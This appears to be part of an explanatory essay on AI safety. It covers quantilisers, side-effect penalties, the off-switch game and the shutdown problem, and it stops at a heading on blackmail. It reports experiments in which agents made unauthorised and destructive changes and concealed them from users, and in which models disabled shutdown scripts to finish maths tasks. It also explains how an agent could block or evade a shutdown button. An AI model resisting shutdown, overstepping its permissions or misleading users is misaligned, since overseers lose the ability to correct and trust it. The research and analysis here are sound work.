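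Write *D(a)* for the chance that an ordinary person takes action *a*, *Q(a)* for the chance that the quantiliser does, and *h(a)* for the harm it would cause, which is zero or more. Throwing away the worst nine-tenths of the actions makes each remaining one ten times likelier, and in general no action becomes more than 1/*q* times likelier. So

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

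If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a 0.1-quantiliser has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. This holds even if the designers got the utility function badly wrong and every disastrous action is in the top tenth. A maximiser takes the disastrous action every time if that action scores highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, whereas a maximiser might choose only from bad ones.

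A quantiliser is also less likely than a satisficer to hand its job to a maximiser, because people rarely do that. Developers could get the same protection by asking a model that imitates people for ten plans and carrying out the best. A harmful plan would have only ten chances to appear, so it would be at most ten times as likely to be carried out as if the model had produced a single plan.

The bound applies to a single choice, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. At one chance in 100,000 per decision, the risk of at least one disaster in 100,000 decisions is 63%, compared with about 10% for ordinary behaviour. The problem is worse for plans with several steps. Suppose a disaster takes six steps in a row and people take each one a tenth of the time, so they take all six one time in a million. If the utility function ranks each of those steps highest,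 a 0.1-quantiliser that chooses one step at a time takes all six every time.

The protection also disappears on the tasks where a superintelligence would be most useful. Suppose only one in a billion of the plans that people might try would cure a disease. To be sure of choosing such a plan, *q* has to be one billionth, and the bound then allows harm to become a billion times more likely. *Embedded Agency* also points out that it isn't clear where developers would find a set of actions they could trust. One participant in a Forethought comment thread calls training a quantiliser an open problem. Google DeepMind doesn't expect weaker optimisation to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it makes a system worse at everything it does.

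Experiments with quantilisers have been small. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tried them on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forwards earned points for leaning forwards, so an ordinary learning system leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers that learned from human play beat the ordinary systems on the true score in all three games, but imitating the human players worked slightly better than quantilising in two of them. Carey also proved that the guarantee can fail if the score leaves out large benefits as well as harms, because a quantiliser may discard the ordinary actions that produced those benefits.

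### Penalising change

Bostrom accepts that a machine with a limited goal might stop if its goal also penalised plans with very wide effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. If its reward counts only the box, it will knock the vase over whenever that is quicker. Designers could add a rule about vases, but they can't list everything a robot might break. A penalty on change gives some weight to the things they forgot, which get none in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

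The penalty can't treat every change alike, because moving the box is also a change. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues developed, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach. Suppose the box can be on either side of the room and the vase can be whole or broken, which gives four situations. The robot can reach all four while the vase is whole. Carrying the box across the room keeps them reachable, because the robot can carry it back. Breaking the vase makes the two situations with a whole vase permanently unreachable.

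*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a related penalty that measures what the agent could achieve instead of which situations it could reach. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which can have nothing to do with its task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give one common form of the resulting reward:

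$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

Here *R* is the reward for the task, and *a*<sub>0</sub> means doing nothing. *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the most the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal *i* if it took an action now and pursued that goal from then on. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

In this example, the robot has two auxiliary goals, taking the vase to the window and pushing a chair to the wall. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each. Going straight through the vase earns 10 for the task but reduces the vase score to 0, so the penalty before weighting is 10/20, or 0.5. Going round the vase earns 9 because it takes longer, and reduces the chair score to 9 because the robot ends up further from the chair, so the penalty is 1/20, or 0.05.

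| Plan | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 9.5 | 5 | −90 |
| Round the vase | 8.95 | 8.5 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 1, the robot still breaks the vase. With a weight of 10 it goes around the vase, and with 200 it doesn't move. Any weight between about 2.2 and 180 works here, but designers can't calculate that range without already knowing about the vase. Overman and Bayati note that the original method has no principled way to choose the weight. The method also gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur, and it requires knowing the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, which nobody can calculate for a complicated world.

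The formula penalises gains as well as losses, so it penalises an agent for seeking power, which can raise its scores on many goals at once. If the robot seized a warehouse full of machinery and could then score 100 on each auxiliary goal, the penalty before weighting would be 9, eighteen times the penalty for breaking the vase. But the disease machine needs laboratories and computers to do its job. If renting a laboratory doubled its auxiliary scores, the penalty would be twice that for breaking the vase, although the rental harms nobody. A weight large enough to prevent a takeover might prevent the cure too.

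The penalty also measures only the agent's abilities, not people's. A machine with its own power supply might pursue its auxiliary goals about as well if the planet became too hot for humans. Killing everyone could then incur very little penalty, unless its auxiliary goals depended on living people. The machine might also avoid the penalty by building a second machine to do the damage, if its own abilities stayed the same.

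### Compared with what?

Every penalty on side effects needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare with. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the penalty also counts changes that other people make, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. A kitchen robot might stop a family from eating dinner, because eating the food is a change that can't be undone.

A penalty avoids this if it compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent never acted, but it can then give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so once the robot has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a medical machine might earn its reward by curing a patient and then let the patient die,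 because the patient would have died without the machine.

Attainable utility preservation instead compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is safe, leaving it alone incurs no penalty, so the robot has no reason to put it back. But doing nothing isn't always safe. For a machine driving a car, it could mean letting go of the wheel, and steering round a pedestrian would then count as a large change. The penalty can also miss slow effects. If a machine has already released a gas that will destroy the ozone layer, its later actions incur no penalty for the damage, because the ozone will disappear whatever the machine does next. The penalty could prevent this only if it applied at the moment of release, and only if the machine foresaw the damage.

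Researchers first tested these penalties on grid worlds, games with a few dozen squares. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation also works in more complex environments. Those environments were also games, in which an AI could cause far fewer kinds of side effects than it could with an office computer.

### Do today's agents avoid damage nobody mentioned?

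A language model has an advantage over the robot in the vase example because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people value. Without any auxiliary goals, it can recognise that a file of passwords matters. That does not guarantee that an agent built on the model will act accordingly, and in 2026 several groups tested whether such agents do.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one unauthorised change, such as sending outside partners notices that nobody had asked for while moving a meeting. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where the agent guessed instead of asking. On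 the clear requests, the rate was 8.4%. An unauthorised change can be harmless, so these rates don't measure how often the agents caused damage.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents did lasting harm in 150 coding tasks. One task was to add the contents of one file to another, using a script that someone could run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked it to change. Four leading models completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without the harm being tested for. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the benchmark included only tasks on which weaker models had already done the harm. But the stronger models repeated many of the same mistakes. Human reviewers also judged 16% of a sample of the tasks invalid, for instance because the user might have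 expected the harm.

Conflicts over resources are closer to the paperclip argument. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 268 cases in which an agent's task needed something another task was already using, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. The agent could disrupt the other task but did not have permission to. Across 17 models, 44.5% of runs ended with the agent's task complete and the other task broken. One agent needed a room for a client meeting, so it cancelled a team's regular meeting and told the user only that the room was booked. Xie and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in real use, and they do not treat such interference as evidence of a lasting desire for power.

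Ignorance explains only part of this. In ClashBench, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and interfered deliberately in more than two-thirds of those. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, with hazards visible on the screen but not mentioned in the instructions. When the user added one sentence describing the hazard, harmful actions by general-purpose models fell by 16 to 81 percentage points, to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Most of these models evidently had the relevant knowledge and acted on it once the hazard was mentioned, so they were not indifferent to harm in the way the paperclip machine is. More reasoning also reduced harmful actions by Qwen3.8-Max from 91.6% to 47.3%. But two models specialised for operating computers still acted harmfully in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases when the user had described the hazard.

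General warnings work less well than specific ones. Telling the agents in ClashBench to avoid affecting existing work only reduced the share of runs that broke the other task from 44.5% to 38.2%. The warning hardly changed how often agents noticed a conflict, but it made them somewhat less likely to interfere when they noticed one.

The software that runs a model can affect whether it oversteps its authority more than the wording of its instructions does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained the only copy of some important passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its authority in 27.7% of runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands did not complete fewer tasks overall, though its figures leave out runs that timed out. In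 a smaller set of paired tests, removing a paragraph that stated what the agent was allowed to do raised the rate for another model, GLM-4.6, from 0% to 17.1%. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks, so the larger figure is not typical.

Low average rates can also hide failures that unusual wording triggers. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI to make small, harmless-looking changes to instructions and revise them based on what an agent did. One agent that was supposed to set up a single restricted account weakened the login security of the whole machine. The search drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of the operating-system cases it started from. Because the search was designed to find failures, this figure doesn't measure how often users encounter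 them.

Asking the user first often prevents damage, but it can leave more work undone. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13–17 percentage points. Getting a model to recognise when it should ask is harder. The models in the main test were told to ask about ambiguous requests, yet they acted without asking in 38.8% of such cases. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that none of the small models trained for the study learned to ask which contact the user meant when a name was ambiguous.

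That paper also describes guards outside the model that block hard-to-reverse actions, much as relative reachability penalises such actions. A guard could save the vase or the only copy of a password file. It could also stop an agent from deleting data that the user wants gone, unless it could tell the two cases apart.

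## Why would a machine with no instinct for survival protect itself?

The disease machine has a reason to stay on even though it places no value on its own existence. Russell makes the same point about a robot that has to fetch someone a cup of coffee. If the robot expects a person to switch it off on the way and it can stop them, stopping them makes the coffee more likely to arrive. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) attributes the robot's reason to its maximising expected utility, not to a built-in instinct.

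### The objection from evolution

Some prominent researchers think that fears of this kind project human psychology onto machines. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue this in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. Animals have a survival instinct, they say, because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI did not evolve that way, so it will lack the instinct unless somebody builds it in, however intelligent it becomes. They conclude that robots will stay under human command even in the worst case, in which people use them to fight a world war.

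The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people happen to combine intelligence with a taste for dominance because both came out of the same competitive process. Amanda Gefter writes in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. One such tale, which she calls "wildly misleading", is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of GPT-4 hiring a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lying to the worker about being a robot.

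In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini supports the objection with an argument from biology. Living things take in energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas current AI systems pursue only goals that people assign to them. But Hossaini thinks digital systems that acquire the agency of living organisms could be dangerous even without great intelligence.

Most of this objection is compatible with the coffee argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and the theorem in which staying on is best with probability *k*/(*k* + 1) doesn't assume a survival instinct either. The robot needs only a goal, which can be one that somebody assigned to it. The objection is a reason to doubt that a machine would have a survival drive, meaning a tendency to protect itself whatever its task, but not that it would protect itself for the sake of a particular task.

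Current models may not have stable goals. The same language model can play a tutor in one conversation and a pirate in the next, and a small change of wording can alter what it tries to do. If a model doesn't keep a goal, survival can't serve that goal. This is a good reason to doubt that such a model would scheme for months to stay in service, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would block a shutdown command halfway through a job, because the goal would only have to last as long as the job. The philosopher Elliott Thornley adds in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that the agent need not really want anything. He compares it to a game-playing program that acts as if it wanted checkmate, which is enough to beat its opponent.

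### Four possible sources

A model could resist shutdown to pursue a goal, but it could also do so because its training rewarded finishing tasks, because it imitates human and fictional characters, or because selection among competing systems favoured resistance.

Developers often train models on mathematics and coding problems and reward them mainly for the right final answer. If a file is missing partway through a problem, a model that gives up gets no reward, while one that finds a way round the obstacle may get it, so training strengthens the habit of getting round obstacles. The model may then treat a shutdown command as another obstacle, even without considering what would happen after it shut down. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, considers this the most likely explanation for the results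 of its shutdown tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) points out that persistence also makes an agent useful on long projects. Developers therefore can't simply train it away and have to teach the agent which obstacles to respect.

A language model may protect itself through imitation, because it learns from text written by people, most of whom want to live. Some of that text is fiction about computers that resist being switched off, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A model that has learned to continue a story plausibly may resist shutdown because the character it is playing would. Chin reports that Anthropic made Claude much less likely to use blackmail in one test by training it on stories about well-behaved AI, along with examples of safety principles. This result fits the imitation explanation, but the safety principles may have caused the change instead.

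Natural selection doesn't require genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers release many versions, build new ones from old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and one hard to deactivate because a company has tied it into its daily operations. The company is more likely to deactivate the easy one, so the hard kind spreads. Suppose the two kinds start in equal numbers, and every year companies withdraw half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, then replace them with copies of those that remain. The hard kind makes up 64% of the total after one year and 95% after five, though none of the systems has tried to survive.

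This partly answers LeCun, because AI systems could undergo selection from now on even if they have no evolutionary past. But selection favours whatever traits buyers want, just as dog breeding mostly favoured obedience because breeders wanted it. If customers prefer AI that is easy to switch off, selection works against self-preservation. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to erode such preferences, though he accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this.

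Each source predicts something different.

| Source | Self-preservation should appear when | It should weaken when |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Shutdown would make the goal less likely | Another system will do the job equally well |
| Training that rewards finishing tasks | A task is unfinished, whoever else could finish it | No task is under way, or training also rewarded stopping on command |
| Imitation | The situation resembles a story about a threatened person or AI | The same facts appear in dull wording, or the model plays a different character |
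| Selection | Several generations of systems have competed | Buyers and developers favour systems that are easy to switch off |

Experimenters could promise a model that an equally good replacement will finish its work. A model that resists shutdown only for the sake of the result should then stop resisting, while a model with a habit of finishing tasks should carry on. A model that is imitating a character from fiction might resist even more, because such stories often involve a newer machine taking over. The test isn't perfect, because a model whose goal is to finish the job itself would also resist replacement. To detect selection, researchers would have to track which systems people keep over several years.

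The reason a model protects itself matters for predicting what more capable systems will do. An agent that protects itself to achieve a goal will find more ways to do so as it gets better at planning, and will hide its intentions if that helps. A habit or an imitated character could still cause harm, but neither gives the model a reason to look for new ways to avoid shutdown when the familiar ones fail. Training could also turn a habit into a goal, so the two may be hard to tell apart in practice.

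### The off-switch game

If a machine protects itself because of its goal, one remedy is to make it unsure whether it has understood that goal correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that wants what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. When the robot has thought of an action, it can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

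Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot gains 4 points by leaving its off switch alone, because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never has a reason to disable the switch if the person is perfectly rational.

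Real people sometimes stop good actions and approve bad ones. If they make the wrong choice at a rate *e*, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4\,e\,(-10) = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. Waiting is worth 5 if the person is wrong a tenth of the time, but only 1 if they decide by tossing a coin, and in that case the robot would do better to bypass them.

More generally, if the robot is at least 50% sure that its action is good, and *p* is that probability, waiting is better only while

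$$e < 1 - p$$

The robot therefore defers to people only if they make fewer mistakes than it expects to make by acting alone. If it is 99% sure that an action is good, it defers only to people who are wrong less than 1% of the time. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and 10 − 10*e* by waiting for a human with error rate *e*, so it does worse by deferring to any fallible human.

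People would sometimes want a machine to keep its user from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the robot judges for itself who is like the toddler. A system that knows far more than its operators could come to see them that way, and an overconfident one would do so too soon. Treating people's error rate as fixed is a simplification, though. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer on serious matters.

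*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty matters. In its model, a fallible person sends the robot information about their preferences, and the robot leaves the switch alone only if it remains uncertain about them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds a complication by letting the person and the robot each know things that the other doesn't. For example, a robot deleting a virus might expect someone who sees only disappearing files to stop it by mistake. Giving either side more information can make the robot defer more or less, so better communication does not reliably solve the problem.

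The game's most important assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. A paperclip machine could be very unsure how to make the most paperclips, but it would learn nothing about that from someone's decision to switch it off. Uncertainty can therefore protect people from the mistakes of a machine that is trying to help them, but not from a machine that is indifferent to them.

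### Why accepting shutdown is hard to specify

Designers could instead try to make accepting shutdown part of the goal. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues proposed four requirements for a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that accepts correction, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It should also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

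It is difficult to make an agent accept being shut down by rewarding it for shutting down. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from finishing its work, and its designers add a reward for shutting down when somebody presses a button. If the reward is 90, the agent does better by keeping people away from the button. If it is 110, the agent does better by pressing the button itself or frightening people into pressing it. The agent has no reason to interfere only if the reward is exactly 100, and the number of points it expects keeps changing as it works, so a fixed reward would not stay equal to it.

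Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had proposed a correction that continually adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same amount whether or not the button is pressed. But an agent with no preference about the button also has no reason to keep it working. If fixing a broken button took any time from its work, the agent would leave it broken, which fails the requirement to repair safety measures.

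Thornley proves that the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise expected utility. In the proof, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. An agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will try to prevent people from pressing the button, and one that prefers the outcome of shutting down will try to cause them to press it. The proof assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has reasonably consistent preferences, and doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.

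An agent could escape this result by having no preference either way, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom lack a preference. If an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. To be useful, the agent has to prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it ranks three facts in a short run equal to two facts in a long run, it must rank four facts in a short run above two facts in a long run. Each long run can therefore be equal to at most one short run, so the agent prefers one run to the other in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

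Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for more later. If it would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, then in some cases it would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow.

Developers could train the agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button or make a copy of itself that ignores the real one. The aversion might also be strong enough for every situation in training but too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

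Thorstad is more optimistic about how far such lessons carry over. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. It may similarly learn that it should honour shutdown requests in general. Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An urgent shutdown request would also give the agent evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, which is the reasoning behind the off-switch game.

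Thorstad argues that the risk of extinction depends on whether an agent would resist people who asked it to stop because it was about to cause a catastrophe. A goal that favours survival may not prevail, on this view, if the agent also has other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, because a catastrophe would defeat many of them. Thorstad is right that neither the coffee argument nor Thornley's theorems establish that an agent would resist in that situation. But the reply works only if the agent gives enough weight to people's wishes, and developers can't take this for granted, since some agents in ClashBench knowingly disrupted other tasks.

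### Making an agent neutral about when it stops

Thornley's own solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer five facts to four if both runs were short or both were long, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts each contained. This is different from ranking them equally. If the agent ranked two runs equally, adding a fact to one would make the agent prefer it, but here the agent would still have no preference after a fact was added to the longer run.

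*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that this pattern of preferences, together with some other conditions, produces an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is. Suppose that if the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, it has an equal chance of a short run with three facts and a long run with eight. Blocking the button would make the long run 99% likely but yield one fact fewer in either run, so the agent would not block it.

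| | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 8 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Block the button | 2 | 7 | 99% | 6.95 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the expected number of facts and blocks the button. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length of run is and adds up the facts it would get from each one. The total is 11 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it blocks it. It leaves the button alone because blocking it lowers the total and, by the agent's standards, brings no benefit.

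Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train such agents in small grid worlds. The agent collects coins before a time limit and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid repeatedly without remembering earlier rounds, and a coin earns less reward if the agent has often chosen the same run length before. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can in that time. In new grids, the trained agents collected about three-quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose. That share was 11–18% higher than for agents with ordinary training. The trained agents also chose fairly evenly between run lengths.

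*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also describes a test in which language models could pay to influence when they would shut down. The training reduced the average chance that they would pay from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. This is encouraging because the models had not trained on such choices. But they still paid in a substantial share of cases, and a model's answers to written questions about a shutdown are much easier to study than its behavior during a long project with a shutdown approaching.

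Neutrality can also make an agent less useful. Thorstad describes a grid in which an agent gets two steps, plus three more if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects every coin, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps would bring a thousand coins. Similarly, a neutral disease machine would use no resources to keep itself running for another week, even if it expected to find the cure that week. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. The loss would matter less if people decided how long the machine runs, as the proposal intends.

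Cullen and colleagues mention proposals to give an agent the goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as the means. Such an agent wouldn't fight to stay on, but it might misbehave to get switched off sooner. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the off-switch game and the shutdown problem in a single model. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales on which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. On such a scale, obeying a shutdown instruction could outrank any amount of success at the task. This would remove Thornley's worry about an aversion that is too weak, but only if developers could train a model to follow the scale reliably.

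Even a machine that was neutral about being switched off could do great damage while it was running. If it had a use for farmland, it would take the farmland until somebody switched it off. It would have no reason to guard the switch, but people would still have to notice the danger and reach the switch in time.

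## Do AI models resist being shut down when researchers provoke them?

Several leading models have disabled the shutdown mechanism or blackmailed the person responsible in experiments where a shutdown threatened the model's task or survival. In some versions they did so nearly every time, but changing the wording can bring the rate close to zero. The experiments are therefore more useful for learning what triggers the behaviour than for estimating how common it is.

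*SurvAIval* (2026), which describes a test of self-preservation in AI agents, counts four behaviors as resistance: arguing openly against the shutdown, stalling, misleading people, and interfering with whatever would remove the agent. A model that complains and then shuts down is still under human control, so it matters which of these behaviors an experiment counted.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

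Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models for Palisade Research. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch them one at a time. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. A model that accepted shutdown would run the command anyway and leave the remaining problems unsolved. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer more problems, for example by disabling the shutdown script.

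Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and in 2% when told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

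Those instructions were in the user's message. Developers can also put instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. This surprised them because OpenAI trains its models to rank developers' instructions above users'. Across all versions of the test that told models not to interfere with shutdown, the highest rate of interference was 97%.

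The same three researchers looked for signs of a survival motive in an earlier, smaller set of experiments, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). In their first 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown 79 times. When they changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", o3 resisted less often, but the other models did not. Every model they tested resisted substantially more often when warned that the computer held its only copy and that after a shutdown "you will never run again".

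The warning could have had this effect because the models valued their survival, or because it served as a cue from fiction. The researchers thought the models probably recognised the situation as made up. A commenter on the post ran a test that helps to separate these explanations. They rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule, under which the model earned points for solving problems until it received a shutdown warning, and after that only for shutting down. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never resisted, and a third model, codex-mini, resisted once. When the commenter added a line very similar to "you will never run again", no model resisted in more than two runs out of 100.

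A model that valued its survival should have reacted to the threat under the scoring rule too. The commenter concluded that these models behave as if they were still in training, with an unseen grader marking their work. The test was informal, and the commenter had refined the wording using two of the three models. But the result fits Palisade's preferred explanation, that training gave the models a habit of finishing tasks.

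### Were the instructions unclear?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, studied a similar test at Google DeepMind. They suspected that models resisted because the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear which took priority. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions of the test.

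| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply | 84% |
| Told that complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted Gemini as complying only if it immediately ran the command, which it did in 7% of runs. In the other 93%, it often just tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, without sabotaging the shutdown. o3 and o4-mini complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

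Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning cited a need to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In a third of the failures in the first version, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% in the second version, which had fewer failures. Replying to comments, one of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room. If a player reaches for the key and a voice says that taking it will end the game, the player may assume that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

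A model that never resists in a thousand runs could still resist on rare occasions. If it resisted in 0.3% of runs, the chance of seeing no resistance in a thousand would be 0.997<sup>1000</sup>, or about 5%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified test, and that the models might have a mild preference for staying on. They argue only that this test is too sensitive to wording to detect such a preference.

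Palisade had heard the objection about conflicting instructions after announcing its first results, and had written clearer prompts in response. These reduced resistance but did not end it. When told to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's clearer prompts and confirmed that these worked less well than their own instructions, which also told the model exactly how to comply.

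The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Schlatter and colleagues attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks in the title of their paper, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found that resistance disappeared once the task was complete. Both results are evidence against a survival drive in these models, because a model with such a drive would have a reason to resist even after finishing its task. Neither result shows whether the models want the problems solved or have a habit of finishing what they start.

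People disagree about how reassuring this is. One commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that protecting oneself to complete a task is exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that an AI could rediscover the reason to do so with each new goal. One of the post's authors replied that a goal people set for one session is much less dangerous than one the model carries from session to session. If people can choose the goal, they can also add a rule that overrides it, such as always allowing a shutdown.

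This reply is persuasive if models give such rules the priority their writers intend, but Grok 4 did so reliably only after the strongest wording. Another commenter pointed out that the original instruction was not very ambiguous. If you told someone taking a maths quiz to let go of their pen when asked, you would be surprised if they hid it. People who write instructions for real agents will not test dozens of wordings first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda themselves see a real risk of accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

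Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from the maths test, because only maths problems were at stake, it was a single study of one kind of task, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 holds only for the runs in which the models had been told to allow the shutdown. The low stakes matter most, because a model that ignores a shutdown warning to finish maths problems might well comply if someone asked it to stop hurting people.

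### Blackmail in a fictional company

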